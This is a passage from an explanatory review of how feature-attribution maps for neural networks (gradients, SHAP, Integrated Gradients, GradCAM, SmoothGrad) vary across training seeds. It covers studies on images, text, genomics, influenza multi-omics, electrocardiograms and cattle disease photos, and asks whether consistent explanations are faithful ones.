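| Pearson correlation | Yes, more strongly if the scores are far apart | No | No | Weakly, if the scores stay small |
| Spearman correlation and MeGe | Yes, more strongly if the ranks are far apart | No | No | Strongly, if there are many such features |
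| Explanation Reliability Index, with Euclidean distance | Yes, more strongly if the scores are far apart | Yes | Yes | Yes, in proportion to its size |

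## How much do explanations change from seed to seed?

Explanations can stay almost the same from seed to seed, or change so much that two networks' relevance maps barely resemble each other. When language models tell sentences apart by a single name, their explanations almost always identify that name as the most relevant word. Image classifiers of similar accuracy can produce gradient maps that differ more than they agree. Results between these extremes are hard to compare because researchers use different measures. For example, the 33 per cent consistency that Watson and colleagues found for chest X-rays can't be converted into a top-k overlap. Researchers also change different things between training runs. Some change only the starting weights, many change everything the seed fixes, and a few change the training data too.

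### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of randomness most carefully. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms), and ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained four pools of 100 networks for each dataset at each of four batch sizes, or 8,000 networks in all. They then compared the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features as ranked by gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP.

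On the tabular data, overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied, either alone or together with the data order and dropout, and higher when only the data order or only dropout varied. The pattern was much the same across the four attribution methods, the batch sizes and the values of k, although sources of randomness with similar overlaps sometimes changed order. A study that changes the seed on data like these is therefore probably measuring mostly the effect of initialisation. On the images, the differences between the sources were much smaller.

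It is unclear why images differ from tables, because the type of network changed along with the type of data. Apicella and colleagues hypothesise that convolutional networks learn similar basic visual features from any starting point. The training settings could also matter. At a batch size of 256, the networks for spoken letters took about 2,200 training steps with a learning rate of 0.001, while those for CIFAR-10 took about 17,600 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. A network that takes fewer and smaller steps may end up closer to its starting weights, so the choice of starting weights would matter more. Separating these explanations would require training both types of network on the same data.

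The comparison also depends on one set of starting weights, which all 100 networks shared in the pools where only data order or dropout varied. On the waveform data, the dropout pools averaged 83.2 to 83.5 per cent accuracy, against 84.0 to 84.5 per cent for the pools with different starting weights. The shared weights were therefore probably a little worse than average, and another set might have led to more or less agreement.

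The size of a Rashomon set is the number of models that perform nearly as well as the best, and does not measure how different those models are. Apicella and colleagues found that larger sets did not consistently bring more disagreement about which features mattered. On the spoken letters, varying the starting weights gave accuracies with a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 for dropout. Fewer networks therefore came within a given distance of the best than with dropout, but their important features overlapped less. On the images, raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points hardly changed the overlap, even where it let in many more networks.

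### Noise and signal in image maps

A small difference between the sources of randomness does not mean that image explanations are stable. In 2023, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks of one type, ResNet18, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Both the starting weights and the order of the data varied. The networks' validation accuracies were all between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues calculated the mean relevance map $\mu$ and a map $\sigma$ of each pixel's standard deviation across networks, and divided the length of one by the length of the other:

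$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

This differs from the signal-to-noise ratio for text in the previous section, which uses variances and ignores the overall level of the scores.

For plain gradients, the average signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 across three architectures and two datasets. At 0.59, the noise is about 70 per cent larger than the signal. Two networks' maps of the same photograph have an expected cosine similarity of roughly $s^2/(1+s^2)$, where $s$ is the ratio, so the similarity is only about 0.26 when $s$ is 0.59.

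Woerl and colleagues repeated the measurement with other attribution methods, including DeepLIFT and GradCAM. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the pixels. GradCAM scores coarse regions of the image using the features in one of the network's layers. The table gives each method's average ratio for ResNet18 and for ResNet101, a much deeper network of the same family.

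| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Plain gradient | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
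| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 1.112 | 0.680 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 1.593 | 1.373 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

The lowest ratios are not far above what unrelated maps would produce. Averaging 30 maps of pure noise does not cancel the noise completely, so their ratio would be about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. SHAP's ratio for ResNet101 on CIFAR-10 is 0.31.

GradCAM's high ratios may exaggerate its consistency. Its standard form discards negative scores, and maps with only positive scores have a mean well above zero even if they are unrelated. Scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of about 1.7. Woerl and colleagues checked their ranking of the methods on four photographs using a measure of structural similarity, and the ranking was much the same. But they also found pairs of networks whose top-layer GradCAM maps differed enough to suggest different interpretations of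 the same photograph.

They also tested how much of the noise comes from the starting weights. The average ratio for gradients was 0.830 when ResNet18 networks shared the same starting weights and only the random choices during training varied, compared with 0.694 when the starting weights varied too. The expected cosine similarity rose from about 0.33 to 0.41, so most of the disagreement remained. This gain may be partly an artefact, because shared starting weights can leave the same trace in every map, and anything the maps share counts as signal in the ratio. The result is consistent with the smaller differences between sources that Apicella and colleagues found on images.

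The noise persisted when the training recipe changed. A slower and more conventional optimiser gave a ratio of 0.79 for ResNet18 on Imagenette, which is better than 0.59 but still below 1. Changing how the network normalises its internal values made almost no difference (0.702 against 0.694).

### Genes that stay and genes that change

In biology, a changed explanation can lead a laboratory to investigate a different gene. In *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, Shaik and Sarmadi (2026) trained graph neural networks to predict from a genome whether *Acinetobacter baumannii* resists carbapenems, which are often last-resort antibiotics. This bacterium spreads in hospitals. Each gene was a node in a graph, with links between neighbouring genes. The networks were about 90 per cent accurate.

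Shaik and Sarmadi tested consistency across five networks trained with different seeds, using ten resistant genomes that all five had classified correctly. They ran GNNExplainer, a method that learns which nodes a prediction depends on, and combined its results into a list of the top 50 genes for each network. Two lists shared 24.2 genes on average, an overlap of 0.48 and a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.32. Two random lists drawn from the 5,606 types of gene in the data would share fewer than one gene on average.

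Nineteen genes were in all five lists, 24 were in at least four and 28 were in at least three. Combined with the average overlap of 24.2 genes between two lists, these counts imply that the lists contained 141 different genes, of which 103 were in only one list. The lists shared a stable core of genes and differed in the rest, rather than falling into groups with different cores. On average, about 21 of the 50 genes in a network's list were in no other list, but someone who had trained only that network would not know which ones.

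The networks do not seem to highlight the core genes for every genome. When Shaik and Sarmadi explained ten genomes susceptible to the antibiotics, the top 50 genes had none in common with the top 50 for resistant genomes. But GNNExplainer is itself partly random, so some of the variation between the lists may come from the explainer and not from training.

Rankings changed a lot even in a study that removed one source of randomness, the order of the data. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise influenza infection in lung cells from their levels of proteins, lipids and other molecules. The dataset had only 60 samples, so every training step used all of them, and only the starting weights and dropout varied. They trained ten networks for each setting and ranked the molecules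 by average SHAP magnitude. Even the eight molecules with the best average ranks moved between the top 1 per cent and somewhere near the middle, although they were usually in the upper part of the ranking. Some molecules that usually ranked very low occasionally ranked high, and a researcher who saw only one of those runs might have chosen such a molecule for further study.

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, worked on a much larger scale, with more than half a million genetic variants from about 300,000 people. Their ten networks predicted height, which is regression rather than classification. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its relevance score across the ten networks by its mean. The median was 0.38 for gradient saliency and about 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, so a typical variant's score varied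 by about 40 per cent of its average. They describe the networks in one place as differing only in the order of the training data, and in another as differing in their starting weights too.

That median covers all the variants, most of which probably have little to do with height, so it doesn't measure agreement about the most important ones. The scores are also average magnitudes, so a variant that raised the predicted height in one network and lowered it in another could still appear stable.

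Changing the data can alter explanations more than changing the seed does. Bensmail refitted a published workflow for finding biomarkers on 20 resamples of its patients. Averaging the explanations gave a panel of 50 genes, but none of these genes was in the top 50 of all 20 refitted models, and no model's top 50 included more than 23 of them. The contrast with the 19 genes common to all five bacterial networks is only suggestive, since the two studies differ in almost everything else.

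Explanations also vary with the type of model. In Shaik and Sarmadi's study, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) and the graph networks shared only 11 of their top 50 genes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared SHAP scores across model types, including tree-based and linear models, on 24 tabular datasets, using only cases in which both models made the same prediction. In 35 per cent of these cases, the rank correlation between the scores was below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed much more than models of different types. A high overlap across seeds therefore does not mean that an equally good model of another type would give the same explanation.

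### Redundant features

Redundant features have the clearest experimental support among the proposed causes of low agreement, although the best-controlled experiment used decision trees, not neural networks. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, simulated datasets with 20 features in four groups of five, with features correlated within each group and independent between groups. They trained gradient-boosted trees with 50 seeds and ranked the features by average SHAP magnitude. For each pair of features, they calculated how often two models ranked them in opposite orders. Random ordering would give 50 per cent. At a within-group correlation of 0.9, the rate was 48 per cent for features in the same group and below 2 per cent for features in different groups. Reversals within groups became more common as the correlation rose.

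Two features are likely to swap ranks if they carry much the same information and are also about equally useful. In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and the trees reversed their order 48 per cent of the time. Average area and average concavity points had a correlation of 0.82 but changed places only 2 per cent of the time, because one was clearly more important than the other. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are both correlated and about equally useful, no ranking can at once be faithful to every model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. This extends the earlier example of models A and B, which relied on different copies of the same feature.

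Neural networks were less consistent than trees on the tumour data. Across 20 networks, 87 per cent of feature pairs changed order more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the trees. KernelSHAP's random sampling caused little of this, since explaining one fixed network 20 times made only 4 to 11 per cent of pairs unstable by the same standard, depending on the sample size. But the training and test data also changed with the seed. Keeping the data fixed reduced the trees' unstable share from 37 to 23 per cent, so the 87 per cent for networks probably also overstates the effect of training randomness. That figure also includes pairs of unimportant features, so the set of top five features could stay the same even if most lower-ranked pairs changed order.

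Redundancy could also explain why the ranks changed in the influenza study, though Claborne and colleagues did not test this. When they trained random forests on only the 10 per cent of molecules that SHAP ranked highest, the forests often still classified the held-out samples perfectly. This suggests that infection leaves signs in many molecules and that a network needs only some of them to classify a sample.

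Irrelevant features can also change a ranking. Claborne and colleagues added between 100 and 4,000 columns of random numbers to the data, and the more columns they added, the further the ranking of the real molecules moved from the original. They speculate that the networks used chance patterns in the added columns, but they did not test this directly. The explanation is plausible because, with 60 samples, some of several thousand random columns are bound to match the labels fairly well.

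### Easy tasks, hard tasks and missing words

For text, agreement depends on what distinguishes the classes. Loncour and colleagues created 10,000 sentences of ten words each. Sentences in one class contained the name "John", and sentences in the other had "James" in its place. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa 200 times, changing the data order, dropout and the starting weights of the classification head, and compared LRP explanations from 100 of the models. The average correlation with the mean explanation was close to 1 for both classes, and only the name had a high relevance score.

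This correlation depends mostly on the one word with a high score. If the scores of the other nine words were noise, two models would still have a top-1 overlap of 1, but their top-5 overlap would be about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for random sets. The result therefore shows that the models agree almost perfectly on the word that mattered, though they may not agree on the rest of the sentence.

When a random word replaced "James", so that only the presence or absence of "John" determined the class, the correlation for sentences without "John" fell to the 0.7 mentioned above. This is good evidence that agreement can differ between the classes of a single classifier.

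Word order had a smaller effect. When Loncour and colleagues shuffled the words of the "John" and "James" sentences before training, agreement fell slightly in nearly every case. They conjecture that the models pick up weak relations between words that have no bearing on the label.

The largest difference in agreement was between two real tasks. The models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and French news reports from opinion pieces with about 96 per cent. Explanations agreed more for the abstracts. Loncour and colleagues think this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, whereas recognising opinion requires a better grasp of how words relate. However, the abstracts were less than half as long, in a different language, and classified by a different pretrained model, so the experiment does not show which difference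 mattered.

The difficulty of a task doesn't by itself predict well how much explanations will disagree. All the models for the artificial sentences were perfectly accurate, yet how much their explanations agreed depended on whether a class had a word of its own. The networks in the influenza study were also nearly perfect on held-out samples, and their rankings still changed a great deal. In Imagenette photographs, Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between prediction quality and the amount of noise in the gradient map. Explanations for an easy task should be consistent if it has a single clue, but may not be if it has hundreds of interchangeable ones.

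The amount of training data may also matter. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues, which found that explanations tend to become more stable as the training set grows.

### Depth, width and the number of weights

Woerl and colleagues trained simple convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, varying their depth (one to four convolutional layers) and width (4 to 128 filters). They trained 20 networks of each kind. Adding layers consistently lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients, while adding filters raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. Including nonlinear operations had the largest effect, lowering the ratio sharply.

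Simple linear networks, whose training has no separate local optima, had the best ratios. This fits the idea that deeper nonlinear networks give different explanations because they settle on different solutions. But Woerl and colleagues note that their results are equally compatible with deeper networks amplifying small numerical differences.

The effect of depth varies by attribution method. The gradient maps of ResNet101 were noisier than those of ResNet18 on both datasets. But the ratio for top-layer GradCAM rose from 2.36 to 3.17 with the deeper network on Imagenette, and the ratios for SmoothGrad and LIME rose slightly on CIFAR-10.

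Reynolds and Pan varied depth too, and concluded that consistency depends more on the attribution method than on the architecture, but their figures only weakly support this. The relative standard deviation was 0.29 to 0.34 with two hidden layers, 0.38 to 0.46 with three and 0.36 to 0.44 with four, depending on the method. Going from two layers to three therefore made at least as much difference as switching from the most to the least consistent method. The slight improvement from three layers to four may not be real, because the three-layer figures come from ten networks and the others from five, and a standard deviation estimated from five networks is typically 5 to 10 per cent lower than one estimated from ten. The data are compatible with consistency falling when a third layer is added and not falling further with a fourth.

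Researchers often cite the number of trainable weights as part of the reason explanations vary between seeds. Caraker and colleagues suggest that neural networks were less consistent than trees partly because more parameters allow more near-optimal models, but they did not test this by varying the number of parameters. In the experiments on width and depth, extra filters and extra layers had opposite effects on the noise although both add weights, which is evidence against any simple rule. The influenza study was inconclusive. As Claborne and colleagues added noise columns, they adjusted the sizes of the layers to match. This made the rankings more stable when part of the network started with layers of 128 units, and less stable when it started with 512.

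The clearest evidence that explanations can agree less when models have more trainable weights comes from Bogaert and colleagues' comparison of encoders. The words ranked most relevant varied far more from seed to seed when the encoder was fine-tuned than when it was frozen. Both groups of models used the same architecture, so depth and width cannot explain the difference. But fine-tuning also lets a model learn relations between words that a small head on a frozen encoder cannot, and the comparison does not separate the effect of learning those relations from the effect of having more trainable weights.

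## Does high consistency show that an explanation is faithful?

Explanations can agree perfectly across seeds without being faithful, because an attribution method may not depend on the model. A method that always gives the highest scores to the first three words of a text has a top-3 overlap of 1 for any two networks, but its scores contain no information about either network. Sengupta and colleagues proved more generally that a method that draws one list of random scores and returns it for every input and every model satisfies three of their axioms and violates only the one about redundant features. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) likewise notes that a constant explanation is the least sensitive to changes in the input. But it also found that suitably reducing an explanation's sensitivity could make it more faithful.

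An edge detector is a less obvious example because its output looks like an explanation, but it only marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph and uses no model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some attribution methods produced maps that closely resembled an edge detector's. People who see the outline of a bird in such a map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird, although the outline comes from the photograph.

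*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. This is reasonable if two networks' relevance maps agree because both networks learned to use the same words, but the maps may also agree because of the text itself, the attribution method or an encoder that both networks started with. Separating these causes requires a comparison with a model that has not learned the task.

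### Trained and untrained text classifiers

Zafar and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 using all 16 combinations of four datasets and four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each). Three of the datasets contained financial news headlines, single sentences from film reviews, and full film reviews, all labelled by sentiment. The fourth contained short biographies labelled with one of 28 professions.

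For each combination, they trained two models whose heads started from different random weights. They also made an "untrained" model by giving the first trained model a new random head. They then compared the models' top 25 per cent of tokens, using only those texts in a sample of 1,000 test texts to which the two models being compared gave the same label.

| Method | Similarity of two trained models | Similarity of a trained and an untrained model | Combinations where these differ by 10 points or less | Tokens removed before the label changed |
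|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68 | 69 | 14 of 16 | 48% |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 12 of 16 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 | 0 of 16 | 27% |

The similarities are mean Jaccard similarities in per cent, and two random sets of tokens would score about 15. The last column comes from a deletion test on the first trained model, in which Zafar and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance until the label changed. A lower figure suggests a more faithful method. When they removed tokens in random order, they had to remove 62 per cent of them on average.

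Judged by the first column alone, gradient saliency is the most consistent method. But its maps for a trained model are as similar to those for a model with a random head as they are to those for another trained model, so the text, the encoder and the method are enough to produce a similarity of 68 without a trained head. For a headline reporting that Nokia shares had fallen by half since the start of the year, gradient saliency picked the same eight tokens for the trained model and the one with a random head, including a comma and a full stop.

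Only SHAP's results suggest that the agreement reflects something the models learned. Its maps for two trained models were far more similar than its maps for a trained and an untrained model. If we replace the chance level in Kuncheva's correction with the similarity to the untrained model, the corrected similarity is about 0.5 for SHAP, about 0.1 for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and slightly below zero for gradient saliency. The one exception for SHAP was RoBERTa on full film reviews, where the similarity was 85 between the trained and untrained models and 50 between the two trained ones. That untrained model seems to have given every review the same label, which Zafar and colleagues attribute to its particular starting weights.

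SHAP's advantage may come partly from the sign of its scores. A random head can easily turn evidence for a class into evidence against it, which moves a word from the top of SHAP's ranking to the bottom. The other three methods score words by vector length, so this reversal would not change their rankings.

The "untrained" models were also partly trained, because they kept the encoder of the first trained model. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned either none of an encoder's layers or the last two, whichever worked better. Where they fine-tuned two, the untrained model shared its encoder with the first trained model, while the second trained model had a slightly different one. This could have raised the similarity to the untrained model. The figures of 68 and 69 therefore don't prove that gradient saliency ignores what a model has learned, since much of that learning may be in the encoder. But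 they do mean that a similarity of 68 between seeds is no evidence that the maps reflect a trained head.

The deletion test measures faithfulness more directly than consistency does, and it ranked the four methods differently. Gradient saliency was the most consistent but did worst on the test, so choosing a method by consistency would have meant choosing the one that seems least faithful. SHAP was slightly less consistent than gradient saliency and did far better than the other three. Integrated Gradients was the least consistent but came second, ahead of SmoothGrad. Four methods are too few to establish a general relationship between consistency and faithfulness.

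Zafar and colleagues also ran the deletion test on the untrained models, where the attribution methods often still did better than random order. For BERT on film review sentences, the untrained model's label changed after 26 per cent of the tokens were removed in SHAP's order, against 49 per cent in random order. They count this as a failure, but a model with a random head still computes some function of the text, and a method can describe that function faithfully. The result does show that a good deletion score is not evidence that the model has learned something sensible.

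Fel and colleagues found the same separation between consistency and faithfulness in image classifiers. They degraded networks by adding noise to the weights of up to 30 per cent of the layers or by mislabelling up to 30 per cent of the training images. Explanations from different networks then agreed less, but the explanations' measured faithfulness hardly changed. An explanation method can therefore describe each network as well as before while the networks become less alike.

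### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues had earlier used the comparison with an untrained network as a general check on attribution methods. They computed a relevance map for a trained image classifier, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They continued downwards, layer by layer, until the whole network was random. If the maps stay the same throughout, they cannot depend on what the network learned.

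Another version of the check uses networks trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the random labels, but the networks did no better than chance on new images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stayed the same after the labels were shuffled would not show how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

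Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both versions of the test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values during backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies those maps by GradCAM's. If both methods behaved the same way in a comparison of seeds, they would look very consistent.

The rank correlation of Integrated Gradients' signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the correlation of their magnitudes stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. This is because the method multiplies its gradients by the input, a step that Fel and colleagues suspected of inflating MeGe. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero, whatever the weights.

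Multiplying by the input can produce a lot of overlap on its own. Suppose a handwritten digit covers 150 of the 784 pixels in an image, and the rest are black, with a value of zero. Two networks that rank those 150 pixels by magnitude in unrelated orders will still share about half of their top 78 pixels (78/150, or 0.52). If they ranked all 784 pixels in unrelated orders, they would share only about a tenth of their top 78. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that multiplying by the input makes maps similar regardless of the model's weights. The paper warns that conclusions from images don't carry over directly to text.

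*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (Valerio and Ticona, 2026) combines the randomisation check with a comparison of retrained models. Valerio and Ticona trained 25 linear heads on each of six frozen image encoders, using five seeds and five data splits. Maps from one half of the heads correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with maps from the other half. When they randomised the head, the correlation with the original map fell to between 0.03 and 0.19.

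Although the encoder stayed the same throughout, this agreement clearly depended on the trained heads, unlike that of gradient saliency in the text classifiers. Each half pools about a dozen heads, so two single heads might agree less than the two halves did.

Valerio and Ticona rejected another method, LeGrad, after a similar check. They randomised the last block of each of three transformer encoders, which changed the predicted class for 4 to 8 of 12 images, depending on the encoder. LeGrad's maps still correlated at 0.93 or higher with the originals. The maps did change when the whole encoder was randomised, so LeGrad does not ignore the model completely, but it did not respond to a change that altered many of the predictions.

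### Why uninformative maps can pass

Researchers still treat the check as a basic test, and *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) calls it the minimum requirement for an attribution method to measure the model at all. But passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, and the method whose maps change most isn't necessarily the best.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise does extremely well on these checks. Methods score well when their maps before and after the weights change are unrelated, as they are if a method returns a new random map each time. They proved this for structural similarity, one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used. Among maps with given averages and no tendency to vary in opposite directions, the expected similarity is lowest when the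 maps are uncorrelated. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which may partly explain why they pass.

Their other objection is that faithful maps should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to a pixel, no weights in the upper layers can make the output respond to it, so its relevance should remain zero. Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in the last part of such a network, the network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanations should have stayed similar too.

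Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every unit in the strong group is at least ten times as active as any unit in the weak group. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, under new random weights, there is at most about a 3 per cent chance that the strong group contributes positively and the weak group contributes more. Image regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore often stay prominent in a faithful map after the upper layers become random.

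In tests on three image classifiers, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each explanation method marked as most relevant and measured how fast the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although the first group had done worse on the check that randomises the model's weights. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanations, but they recommend using the check only to see whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods by the size of the effect.

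Comparing explanations across seeds and checking whether they change when the weights are randomised rule out more faulty methods together than either test does alone. A method that always returns the same map fails the randomisation test, because its map does not change. A method that returns noise fails the seed comparison, because the overlap between its maps stays at chance level. But a useless method could still pass both tests. For example, a method could trace the edges of a photograph if the network gives the correct class a high score, and return noise otherwise. Well-trained networks would all get the same edges and random networks would get noise, but the maps would not show which features the networks used.

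### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, applied all three kinds of test to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Their dataset had about 874,000 recordings from 192,000 patients, with each recording reduced to one representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnostic classes, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained ten networks from different random initialisations, 90 in all. Accuracy was high for every class. They compared 12 attribution methods on recordings from 250 patients who were not in the training data.

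Most methods had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65 across initialisations. Guided GradCAM had the lowest, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, at 0.82. Averaged over the methods, consistency varied little between diagnoses, from 0.54 to 0.62.

Arends and colleagues ran the weight check on one network, which detected atrial fibrillation, randomising it from the output layer downwards. Within the first three steps, the network's accuracy fell, and so did the correlation with the original maps for every method. For most methods, the correlation ended near zero. For gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, it fell more slowly and did not reach zero even when the whole network was random. The most consistent of the 12 methods therefore produced maps that partly resembled those from a network with random weights.

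Arends and colleagues conclude that these methods do not depend fully on what the network learned. If so, some of SmoothGrad's 0.82 is uninformative, though the study does not show how much. SmoothGrad's averaging could also raise the score by removing noise that would otherwise hide what two maps have in common, whether or not the networks learned it. Even a network with random weights may respond most to the tall spike in a heartbeat, and a faithful map of that network would then mark the spike too. The check covered only one network and one diagnosis.

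SmoothGrad did best on the remaining test. Arends and colleagues altered the most relevant 1 per cent of each recording, then the next 1 per cent, and so on up to 30 per cent, replacing each value with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise. They measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen recording with the diagnosis a higher score than a randomly chosen recording without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the original networks scored above 0.95.

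| Method used to choose the values | AUROC after altering 30 per cent |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Gradient saliency, Gradient × Input and DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| GradCAM | 0.92 |

The same method ranked best on both consistency and the alteration test, but Guided GradCAM was the least consistent and GradCAM did worst on the test. Because the test makes small, noisy changes, it may also favour gradient-based methods, which measure sensitivity to small changes. Even so, SmoothGrad evidently identified values that mattered to the networks. Its maps kept some resemblance to the originals when the weights were random. This is a reason to discount some of its consistency, but not to dismiss its maps as unrelated to the model.

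SmoothGrad did less well in an earlier study of brain scans. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, trained networks to recognise what people were doing or experiencing during a scan, such as moving a hand or feeling pain. They trained ten on each of three datasets and combined the explanations. To test faithfulness, they set the most relevant parts of each scan to zero and recorded how much they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance.

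Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were generally more faithful on this test than gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. The latter three did better overall when Thomas and colleagues randomised the weights or labels, and their maps also agreed better with independent evidence about which brain regions are involved. The methods that did better on the randomisation checks and agreed better with outside knowledge were therefore not the most faithful.

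### The same place for different reasons

Even if every map is faithful, networks whose maps agree on location may rely on different properties. Fel and colleagues note that a network's maps for two images can highlight the same pixels although its decisions depend on different visual features. The same can happen with maps from two networks. In a medical example from Arends and colleagues, a map that highlights the T-wave, a small bump late in each heartbeat, may reflect the wave's height, its shape or the time since the heartbeat began. If one network relies on the height and another on the timing, their top-k sets could be identical. A doctor who took this as confirmation that both networks made the diagnosis for the same reason would be mistaken, even though both maps correctly identified the location.

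### When every model relies on the same wrong cue

A consistent and faithful explanation can also describe a model that is wrong about the world. In the earlier example, networks from every seed relied on a metal token in chest X-rays. The explanation correctly describes what the networks use, and a radiologist who saw the token highlighted would know not to trust the networks. Their agreement is not independent confirmation that the token is a sign of disease, because they all learned from the same images.

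The cattle study shows how strong a misleading cue can be. Classifiers using five of the six encoders recognised all 103 cases of foot-and-mouth disease in a separate set of photographs. Valerio and Ticona then shrank every photograph to a grid of 4 × 4 coloured blocks, too coarse to show a blister or a lump. A simple classifier trained on these grids still recognised 65 per cent of the foot-and-mouth cases. Its average accuracy across the three classes was 53 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When Valerio and Ticona shuffled the training labels, this average fell to 37 per cent, so the grids did contain useful information.

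That information was mostly about how people had taken the pictures. Many photographs of foot-and-mouth disease were close-ups of a mouth held open by gloved hands, while photographers had often stood further back for lumpy skin disease. Valerio and Ticona say that this does not prove their encoders used the composition. But if all 25 heads had used it, the near-perfect agreement between their maps would not have revealed the problem. The maps might have looked convincing, since a network that recognises a close-up of a mouth and one that recognises blisters could both highlight the mouth.

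Testing on photographs from another source is the usual way to expose a misleading cue, but it works only if the cue is not correlated with the disease in those photographs. In this study, the coarse grids still worked on the separate photographs from other collections because each disease was photographed in its own way in those collections too.

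## When explanations differ between seeds, is the model or the attribution method responsible?

Two networks' explanations can have low overlap for two reasons. The networks may use different features, in which case their relevance maps should differ. Or they may use much the same features, but the attribution method misrepresents at least one of the networks. Either cause, or a mixture of both, can produce an overlap of 0.2, so the score alone can't identify the cause.

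The attribution method's errors may be random, like the sampling noise in KernelSHAP and LIME, or systematic, like those of a deterministic method with an unsuitable baseline, and no single test detects both.

### Running the method twice on one model

The easiest test is to run the attribution method several times on one trained network and one input, and measure how well the resulting maps agree. If they agree almost perfectly but maps from different networks do not, sampling noise is not the cause. If they agree no better than maps from different networks, noise alone could explain the disagreement between networks, so that disagreement is not evidence that the networks differ.

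For results in between, there is a rough correction based on correlations. Let $r_{\text{within}}$ be the correlation between two runs on the same network and $r_{\text{between}}$ the correlation between runs on different networks. If the noise is independent from run to run and equally large for both networks, their noise-free maps have a correlation of

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{between}}}{r_{\text{within}}}$$

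If attributions correlate at 0.45 between networks and at 0.60 between repeated runs on the same network, dividing the first figure by the second gives a corrected correlation of 0.75, so much of the disagreement between networks would be noise from the attribution method. Top-k overlap has no such simple correction, but researchers can average the attributions from many runs on each network before choosing the top k features.

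Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared the two sources of disagreement on four tabular datasets by changing either the model's seed or the seed that selects the 100 background rows that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. Changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, but changing the SHAP seed caused more on the two with about 45,000 rows. On one of the large datasets, which concerned credit, the feature that usually ranked first for one type of neural network did not rank first in about 30 per cent of SHAP runs with the same network and input.

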